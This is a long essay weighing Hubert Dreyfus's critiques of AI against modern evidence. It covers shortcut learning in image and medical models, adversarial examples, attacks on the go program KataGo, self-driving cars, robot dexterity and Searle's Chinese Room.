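The Dreyfus brothers were inconsistent about how much a network must share with humans to generalise as they do. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) includes needs, desires, emotions and a humanlike body that can get hurt. The 1992 article lists the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, along with socialisation. The book gives a similar list but qualifies it with "perhaps". Dreyfus also accepted that engineers might one day copy the brain's mechanisms, at least for restricted tasks. He claimed that a network must be like us to generalise as we do, and that building one enough like us was very unlikely.

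The article adds that even tens of thousands of examples do not fix all of a network's many adjustable weights. Two networks could therefore agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, whereas human experts tend to agree despite learning from different cases. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that experts agree partly because they all started from similar lessons. They saw no theoretical reason why networks should fail at chess, where biological needs and social behaviour hardly matter.

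Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates the problem with someone who has only eaten apples indoors. That person's experience does not settle whether apples are edible outdoors. Brey agrees that people need a body to learn to handle objects, but doubts that abstract thought depends on having one, since people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason. However, those people learned to think while they had working bodies, and Brey treats whether abstract thought could develop without one as a separate question.

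### The network that looked for tanks

The brothers illustrated their argument with a story in which the army wanted a network that could spot tanks hidden in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks and, on another day, with tanks behind the trees. The trained network told the two sets apart, even when tested on photographs held back from each set during training. But it failed on new photographs taken in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures without tanks came from a cloudy day and those with tanks from a sunny one.

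The network in the story could learn the wrong feature because several rules fit the training photographs equally well. Suppose a photograph has only two features, whether it contains a tank and whether the day was sunny. Four rules give the right answer for every picture in the original sets.

| Rule: answer "tank" if | Tank, sunny (in training) | No tank, cloudy (in training) | Tank, cloudy | No tank, sunny |
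|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a tank | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| it is sunny | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| both are true | Yes | No | No | No |
| either is true | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

More photographs from the same two days would not rule out any of the four rules. One picture of a tank on a cloudy day would rule out the second and third, and one of an empty forest on a sunny day would rule out the fourth. Real photographs have far more than two features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a training set that covers 1,000 of them still leaves 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rules that fit.

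The tank episode probably never happened. The brothers' article calls it a "legend", but Dreyfus's book tells it as fact. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected many versions and found no original source for any. In some versions the weather is reversed. In others the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or the two rolls of film were developed differently. One version is set in the 1991 Gulf War, with robot tanks that shoot at everything on hazy days.

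The most likely origin of the tank story is a question at a conference. *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who remembered a talk in Los Angeles, roughly half a century earlier, on training a network to detect tanks. Fredkin had suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone had checked.

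Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that their method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The project's researchers already used a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so their network probably could not have made the famous mistake. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk adds that nobody from such a project has ever come forward to clarify what happened.

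Something very similar did happen to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Gwern quotes. Dietterich's team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 kinds of insect in alcohol. Student workers had photographed one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but when the team mapped which parts of each picture it was using, they found that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects.

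### Shortcuts in hospitals and photographs

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues attributed such errors to shortcuts, which they defined as rules that work on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fail on data that differ systematically. In their demonstration, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the positions changed.

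Networks trained on ordinary photographs make similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH scans. Small marks, such as a metal token that staff place in the picture, showed where a scan came from, and a network could identify the institution more than 99.9% of the time.

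Zech's team scored the pneumonia network by how often it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scores 0.86. The network scored 0.93 on new patients from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on patients from a third. It had learned a good deal about hospitals, but it had also learned something about pneumonia, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and 0.82 is well above guessing. Geirhos and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that the model made good predictions without learning much about pneumonia at all.

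Later medical models have the same weakness. In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. On the same scale, the networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although knees contain no such information. The networks were using other information in the images, such as traces of where the X-ray was taken. In 2025 Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested ten large models for analysing tissue samples under the microscope. Only one model's internal representation was influenced more by the tissue's biology than by the medical centre the sample came from, and the difference was slight.

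Models that combine vision with language can also take a shortcut by answering from the wording of a question. *GridVQA-X* (2026) notes that such models often predict an answer without using the picture. An Vo and colleagues (2025) showed leading models familiar things with one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes, and asked them to count. The models averaged 17% accuracy, mostly because they gave the normal number. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test that pairs normal pictures with misleading ones, concludes that shortcuts are hard to prevent when training supplies the right answers without the reasons for them.

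### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see cows and hospital tokens, but networks also respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. In an adversarial example, somebody alters an image so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the network changes its answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is often using patterns that do predict the right label, whereas many researchers had thought of these errors as meaningless quirks of the network.

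They defined a feature as a number f(x) calculated from an image x. For a choice between two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an opponent has changed every image by the worst small amount δ:

average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0.

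A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary images, yet invisible changes can reverse it.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs in ten categories and made changes invisible to a person, until an existing network classified each photograph as the next category. They then gave it that category's label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person every label was wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 44% right, where guessing would give 10%. Everything a person would notice in the training images was paired with the wrong label, so the network can only have learned from the invisible changes.

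This is a good example of what the brothers meant by a different definition of "type". But it counts against their claim that networks trained on the same cases may differ completely on new ones. An altered image that fools one network often fools others too, because they have learned the same patterns that people can't see.

These changes also have some effect on people. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two barely altered versions of the same picture, one altered to make a network classify it as a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose that version more often than chance, even when the picture contained nothing like a cat.

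Defences have improved slowly. The usual one is to create altered images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on altered images from the same kind of ten-category collection, compared with nearly 100% for the best networks on ordinary images. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise this to about 90% but no higher. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the alterations change what a small picture seems to show.

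### Odd play against superhuman go programs

Dreyfus knew of an early program, written by Gerald Tesauro, that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It reached the level of a good tournament player, which surprised Tesauro. Dreyfus remarked that nothing in the method guaranteed that the program would generalise correctly to a new situation.

KataGo, a go program far stronger than any person, also learned mainly from games against itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at go in general. A player captures a group of stones in go by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to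 save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading programs.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. Some stopped known attacks, but each failed against an attacker trained to beat it.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions with such rings, set up by hand, to KataGo's training | 91% |
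| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general fact that a surrounded ring can die, which a beginner can work out from the rules.

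Despite these defeats, Dreyfus's 1965 forecast for go was wrong, since the programs still easily beat people who play normally. The defeats fit his warning about new situations well, but they don't fit his explanation, because go is as formal as chess and the Dreyfus brothers had said that bodily needs hardly matter in such games. An amateur can see the danger to the ring by knowing the rules and counting empty points.

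### Bodies or data

Statisticians and computer scientists predicted the same errors without mentioning bodies. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples cannot classify anything new. The tank table shows why, since two rules give "yes" and two give "no" for each of the two unseen combinations. The learner needs what Mitchell called a bias, meaning any reason other than the examples for choosing one rule over another. Dreyfus cites a similar statistical argument, by Stuart Geman and colleagues, in a note to his book. Both sides therefore accept that a learner needs more than examples. They disagree about whether the missing preferences must come from a life like ours.

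A network's design can make it favor some features over others. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have learned the shortcut of telling stars from moons by their position. Its design makes it favor shape over position, even though it has no body.

Having a body does not prevent shortcuts either. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, which surprised researchers because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. In the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to attack German ones. According to Gwern, the dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead, probably because of the smell of the fuel. Some students also take a shortcut when they pass exams by memorising the book, even though they have the human bodies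 and culture that Dreyfus could say rats and dogs lack.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of more varied training data. If networks fail because many rules fit the data, adding data that rule out the wrong rules should reduce the errors, but better data should not be enough if networks fail because they lack a body.

One such change came with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But CLIP scored 72% to the older network's 33% on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, and 60% to 25% on sketches. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes separately and found that the greater variety of the training pictures explained most of the improvement, while the number of pictures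 and the use of language contributed little.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this even more directly in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Photographs contain faint traces of the camera and of file compression, and these traces often correlate with the subject. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. The researchers assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and varied how often a picture had its category's setting rather than a random one. The stronger this link, the more the network relied on compression to recognise objects. When the link was strong, the network also did worse on normal pictures. With no link, it identified the compression setting at close to chance.

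Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, which is about ten times larger than the standard version, were more sensitive to the compression traces. The link between compression and category was also stronger in the larger collection. This supports the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts do not disappear just because a dataset grows. Gwern had expected large collections from many different sources to gradually remove such shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by weakening the link, or by randomly blurring the training pictures and changing or removing their colours.

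Networks can also learn a more human sense of similarity. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and others tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard network 22%. After training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the same kind of network chose the shape 81% of the time. A much larger network from Google reached 87% in 2023.

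Dreyfus's reply to this kind of evidence was that a person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence. Engineers blur pictures because they know that blurring doesn't change which animal a picture shows. They also flip training pictures from left to right at random, which teaches a network that mirror images are alike, a similarity Dreyfus traced to our bodies. The reply is fair, but it gives up the stronger claim that a network needs a body of its own. If people can pass on their sense of similarity through examples, the network can acquire it without one. The reply is also weaker for CLIP, since nobody chose its 400 million pictures one by one to teach it what matters.

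The brothers' argument passes the timing test for the failures of modern networks, though Fredkin and Mitchell had seen the problem earlier. It does well on specificity, because the tank story describes a network that succeeds on unseen pictures from the original collection and fails on pictures taken later, which is almost exactly what happened with the chest X-rays. On the reason test, the argument is half right. The examples do leave too many rules open, but the evidence does not show that only a humanlike body and upbringing can narrow them down. The argument fails the rival test because the statistical account predicts the same errors. The results on persistence are mixed. More varied data greatly reduced the mistakes about backgrounds, textures and camera traces, as the statistical account predicts. Adversarial images and the rings in go have been much harder to fix, but that does not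 favour the brothers' explanation, since no one has shown that a body would help with either.

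## Driving and robot hands

Driving a car and picking up an egg test whether a machine needs a body more directly than spotting a tank in a photograph or winning at go, which don't involve moving anything. They also separate two claims within the argument from embodiment. The weak claim is that bodily skills will be the hardest human abilities to mechanise, and the strong claim is that even abstract thought needs a body. A machine that proves theorems but fumbles with a door handle would support the weak claim and count against the strong one.

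### Why abstract thought might need a body

Dreyfus, who had declined to defend the strong claim in 1965, argued for it at length in *What Computers Can't Do*. Simon had forecast flexible thinking long before flexible senses and limbs, and Dreyfus asked what would follow if the thinking depended on them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. All intelligent behaviour relies on recognising patterns. A chess player has to see which part of the board matters, and a listener has to hear which words someone is saying.
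2. People recognise complex patterns by anticipating a whole that is still partly vague, and then filling in the details. Someone looking at the front of a house takes it to have a back, without picturing any back in particular.
3. These expectations belong to the body. People catch a rhythm by getting ready to move with it, and they learn to feel silk by learning how to move a hand over it.
4. A digital computer takes in a piece of information explicitly or not at all, so it cannot have vague expectations.
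5. A digital computer therefore cannot be intelligent, even if engineers give it wheels and an arm.

Dreyfus added that bodily skills carry over from one sense to another. A person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance, but Dreyfus thought a computer would have to compare a list of visual features with a separate list of tactile ones. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), he gave the example that mountains are tall for us, and passable or not, because of what a human body can do.

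He saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body, as long as they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. He denied only that a digital computer could control such an agent.

The third step is the weakest. The examples show that people use their bodies to recognise things, but not that recognition requires a body. The conclusion has also held up poorly, since the language models that helped prove famous theorems in 2026 have no bodies. Dreyfus's defenders can answer that these models learned from text written by people who do. That is true, and it may matter for words like "rough", but it is a much weaker claim than his, which was that an intelligent agent needs a body of its own. His claim passes the timing test but fails the test of persistence, because computers learned to recognise speech and prove theorems through more data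 and computing power, without bodies.

### The ping-pong dispute

Dreyfus also doubted that a computer could control a body well. His example was an MIT project to connect a mechanical arm to a television camera. The arm could pick up blocks, but he thought the method would not extend to harder movements. Two points that are close together can take quite different movements to reach, as when you scratch your ear and then your back. A programmer has to calculate such movements, and the calculations grow with the number of joints. In a game like ping-pong, the computer would also have to finish them before the ball arrived, so Dreyfus called the outlook "not very promising".

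Dreyfus thought people manage without calculating. A blind man feeling his way with a cane notices what the cane touches, not how it presses on his palm. Dreyfus suggested that skills begin with random movement. Someone who waves an arm and happens to touch something they need can do the same again without knowing any geometry.

Papert found this absurd. He wrote that whether a particular arm can move fast enough to meet a ball is a routine technical question, and that the phenomenologists Dreyfus cited had nothing to contribute to it. The MIT robot was slow because its builders had chosen an electronic eye that was easy to program but slow to use. They had made it ten times faster while Dreyfus's article was in press, and the same robot had already caught a ball. Papert also objected that we cannot infer how a machine must perform a skill from how the skill feels to a person who has it.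 He added that he had started the story about a ping-pong robot himself, as a joke.

Sony has since built a ping-pong robot arm, Ace, which uses nine cameras placed around the court, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). In April 2025 it beat elite players but not professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals. The results against three of the seven come from internal matches without outside umpires, and all eight were new to playing against Ace. Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men.

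Papert was right that robot table tennis was a matter of engineering, but he underestimated the difficulty. He thought miniaturised military technology would be enough, and a robot as good as Ace took nearly sixty more years. Dreyfus was wrong about the prospects for such a robot, but his account of how skills begin was better than Papert allowed. Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, which is close to "do that again". But its training also relied on physics, because Ace practised in a simulator that Sony's engineers built from equations for the ball's flight and its bounce off the table and racket, with learned corrections.

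### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus pointed out in 1972 that computers had done best at abilities once thought uniquely human, such as logic, and worst at those we share with animals. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible.

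In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that early AI programs played games and proved theorems almost at the first attempt, while larger programs on more powerful computers could only sometimes, "with luck", find and grab a block. A good camera picture reached the computer as about a million numbers, with nothing to mark where one object ended and another began. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that Moravec worked with, computed for about 15 minutes before each metre it moved and needed about five hours to cross a large room.

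Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, so they work well and without our noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because we are still bad at it, so a machine can match us without being very good at it either. This explanation supports the weak claim without relying on phenomenology, and it gives no reason to think that a digital computer can never acquire bodily skills.

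Moravec was closer to Dreyfus on the strong claim than people tend to remember. He believed that human reasoning works only because older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it, and in 1984 he considered mobile robots the most likely route to common sense. Language models instead learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

Erdil (2024) states the paradox cautiously in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, writing that how hard a task is for people "at best weakly correlates" with how hard it is for AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers pay attention to only some kinds.

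| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices or hit songs |

Narayanan argues that researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. If you look only at the tasks where the two differ, whatever is easy for people will seem hard for machines, and vice versa. He also points out that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a skill that is hard for machines until neural networks improved abruptly around 2012.

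This is a good objection to using the paradox to predict what machines will do next. It weakens the historical comparison less, because researchers in the 1960s worked on chess programs and robot arms at the same time, and the arms fell behind. The weak claim held for several decades. But Simon had expected this, and Moravec explained it by evolution, so it does little to support Dreyfus's philosophy over theirs.

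### From learner to expert driver

Driving is a bodily skill that many people learn as adults, with an instructor who states the rules aloud. Polanyi used it as an example of tacit know-how, writing that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace a driver's skill. The Dreyfus brothers later used it in *Mind over Machine* (1986) to illustrate a five-stage model of how people acquire skills.

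| Stage | What the learner relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about things anyone can identify | Changes up a gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Rules plus cues learned from experience | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | A deliberate choice of what to attend to | Leaving a motorway, decides that speed is what matters and works out whether to brake |
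| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters, followed by a decision | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake or ease off |
| Expert | An immediate sense of what matters and what to do | Eases off by the right amount without deciding to |

The brothers thought that experts, like chess players, respond directly from long experience. They concluded that a program that follows rules would never get beyond competence, however many rules its programmers added. This contradicted the usual view that experts follow the same rules as beginners, only faster and without noticing.

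The five-stage model describes what becoming skilled is like but doesn't explain what happens in the brain. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) argued that skilled action doesn't require representations in the mind or brain, and used simulated neural networks to show how this could work. The five stages are therefore an argument against cars that follow written rules, but not against cars that learn.

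The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a similar distinction, perhaps without meaning to. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they asked which jobs computers would take over and gave the example of a lorry driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the position, size and likely danger of cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a police officer, all at once. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce what the driver does.

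They looked right in March 2004, when the US Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert. There was no traffic, and the best vehicle covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. In 2010 Google announced that its cars, with a person ready to take over, had driven 140,000 miles on public roads.

Levy and Murnane's claim has held up rather well as a statement about rules. Nobody wrote down what a driver does in a left turn. Engineers do build in detailed maps and traffic laws, but today's driverless cars rely on neural networks to recognise what is around them and predict what it will do next. Levy and Murnane were wrong, though, to infer that computers would not replace the driver.

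In 2018, researchers at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, trained a network called ChauffeurNet to copy human drivers from about 30 million examples. Copying alone was not enough. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane or come close to a crash, so the recordings contained very little about how to recover. The researchers had to create examples of recovery by nudging the recorded car off course, and also penalised the network for collisions and for leaving the road.

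### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Self-driving cars progressed more slowly than their developers expected. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) reports that in 2015 the head of Google's self-driving car project said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Waymo now operates in 11 cities, but it is still impossible to buy a fully self-driving car.

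According to Understanding AI, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, at least in the places and conditions where the company operates them. This shows that a computer can learn to drive. The biggest remaining obstacle may be the enormous number of unusual situations on real roads.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. The ban is consistent with the company's crash record, because a car can enter a closed road without hitting anything.

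The mistake does look like something Dreyfus might have described, and it is an instance of the relevance problem. A person who sees patrol cars holding back traffic understands, without needing a rule, that the police want everyone to stop. A car that tries to go round them may have identified every vehicle correctly but failed to infer why they were there.

But the know-how argument implied a much broader failure. A machine that can use only what people have spelled out for it should fail at ordinary driving, including the left turn. Waymo's cars handle ordinary driving every day and go wrong mainly in unusual situations. The five-stage model fits this pattern better because it attributes expertise to long experience of similar cases, so expertise should be least reliable where such cases are few. However, anyone who sees the car as a statistical learner would expect the same pattern, so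 the closure passes the timing test but not the rival test. People also make mistakes around roadworks, and nearly 900 people died in crashes in American work zones in 2023.

Driving also bears on embodiment. A Waymo car has wheels, sensors and instruments that measure its acceleration, so it has a body in a limited sense, but it has no needs and feels no pain in a crash. Wheels and sensors under a computer's control have mostly been enough for driving, although Dreyfus thought they would not be enough for skills of this kind.

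### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Using hands has turned out to be harder for robots than driving. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s and one of whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave a reason in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He was writing about robots with a roughly human shape, which companies such as Tesla and Figure hope will do almost any manual job. Both companies planned to train them largely on video of people using their hands.

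Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data has worked spectacularly for speech, images and text. He argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using methods developed for other purposes. In speech recognition, for example, engineers usually cut the microphone signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into bands of frequencies before a program learns from it. This method draws on decades of work by telephone companies on which parts of a voice a listener needs. Language models similarly benefit from writing, which had already broken language into units that people could store and send.

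Nobody has developed a standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a demonstration of their importance from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches, failed to pick one up from the table, and needed about four times as long, although she could still see normally and had feeling in the rest of her hand. A robot that learns only from video also lacks the touch information she lost.

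Brooks concluded from this that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would not be used profitably for more than ten years, which means late 2035 at the earliest. His forecast also reflects a rule of thumb that a new technique rarely gets from a laboratory demonstration to a working product in under ten years. He has a commercial interest, since his current company sells warehouse robots on wheels.

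Two readers replied below Brooks's essay. One pointed out that many people had also expected that no machine could master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. The comparison is fair, but language models had an internet full of text to learn from, and no comparable data exists for hands. The other reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she handles things very differently from other people, in a way that would not suit factory work, and that no one without touch can reach into a bag they cannot see into and pull out the right object.

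Brooks thinks machines could become dexterous if researchers collected the right data, so his argument is not an in-principle one. He praises a group at MIT for trying to collect it. The group's robot hand sits next to the hand of the person controlling it and records readings from its own touch sensors as the person moves. Brooks's argument is also easier to test than Dreyfus's, because it implies that more video will not be enough and that touch data will help.

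### Socks, car parts and stairs

The same month, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 challenges for humanoids, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. They included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. According to Understanding AI, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the 15 within three and a half months. Its staff repeatedly steered a robot through each task, then trained a model on the recordings. Training it to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts overall and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

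Progress was much faster than Holson expected, which suggests robots can learn more from demonstrations than Brooks's essay implies. But in January 2026 Holson published a harder list, with tasks such as making a bed, hammering in a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, nobody seemed to have announced a solution to any of them.

Robots already working in warehouses do much simpler things. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a robot from Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and it needed about five minutes of training for every new product. Galbot said its newer installations are twice as fast. Such narrow jobs do little to refute Brooks's forecast. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that Atlas, the humanoid from Boston Dynamics, moves gracefully when it touches only the floor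 but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

Robots have improved faster at planning than at handling objects. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models, which adapt chatbot technology to take in video and ordinary language and produce movement commands. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, says that if someone tells such a robot "I'm thirsty", it can infer that the person probably wants a drink and plan the steps for fetching one. Programmers used to have to write those steps by hand, and the argument from tacit know-how implied that they always would. The new models count against that argument, but a robot can plan the right steps and still lack the skill to carry them out.

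Robots can now do backflips, and in August 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. Handling objects is harder for them because objects move and change shape when touched, whereas, as one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". Walking also still needs work. A reporter for Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their humanoids could manage any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics replied, "Not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved.

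Kuindersma's explanation is close to Brooks's. Most of today's robots learn which positions to move through, but not how hard to push. An egg and a steel copy of it look alike in a video, but a hand has to hold them differently, and neither video nor most human demonstrations record the forces. Engineers have known for forty years how to control force in a single task. To make an arm write on a whiteboard, for instance, they program it to behave as if it had a soft spring pointing into the board and a stiffer one along the surface. That takes detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, and nobody has found a way to generalize it. Many robots compensate by moving slowly, so that small position errors do less harm. This may be partly why Physical Intelligence's robot took so long.

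Russ Tedrake of MIT argues that the main obstacle is control rather than hardware, because today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them remotely. This is a problem for Brooks's argument, since remote operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. It seems to fit Dreyfus's argument better, because the operator brings a lifetime of bodily experience to the task. But it also shows that the experience does not have to come from the body doing the work, and a model can learn from recordings of what the operator does.

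The weak claim is still roughly true of hands, more than fifty years after Dreyfus wrote about the MIT arm. It passes the timing test and is fairly specific, but Brooks and Kuindersma can attribute the failures to missing data on touch and force. Better data would help settle the cause. Dreyfus expected a digital computer to fall short even with a sense of touch, so if robots become dexterous once they train on touch data, Brooks will have been right about the cause.

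## The Chinese Room and tests of understanding

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that computers do not understand language. It concerns a machine that answers as well as a person, so researchers cannot check it by looking for mistakes, as they can check Brooks's argument about touch by watching what robots drop. Critics who treat a machine's mistakes as evidence for Searle's argument have to assume that a machine without understanding will eventually make mistakes. Searle did not assume this, but researchers can test it, and several recent experiments bear on it.

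### A man with a rule book

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's program could make the same inference because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that such a program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

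In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle imagines carrying out a program by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which look to him like meaningless squiggles. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, but he does not know this. He follows rules written in English for which shapes to hand back in response to others. Eventually his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories. Searle concludes that good answers and the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

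The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the core of this as a short proof:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle's wider argument has three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. The thought experiment also supports the third premise. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument by noting that recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form alone is not enough for crumbliness, yet following a recipe produces a crumbly cake. A running program, like a recipe being followed, is a physical process and not just a text. Searle agreed that physical causes matter, but he thought the relevant ones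 were the brain's, which a program does not reproduce.

A 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich used people as computer parts before Searle did. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

### Three replies

According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know which symbol means "hamburger".

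Some defenders of the systems reply say that there would then be two minds in one head. The philosopher David Cole notes that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's. So if anyone understands the questions, it is not Searle, and his failure to understand them does not show that nobody does. Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that his stomach also processes information in a sense, and nobody thinks it understands anything. He is right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence of a second mind, but his thought experiment shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which defenders of the reply had already accepted.

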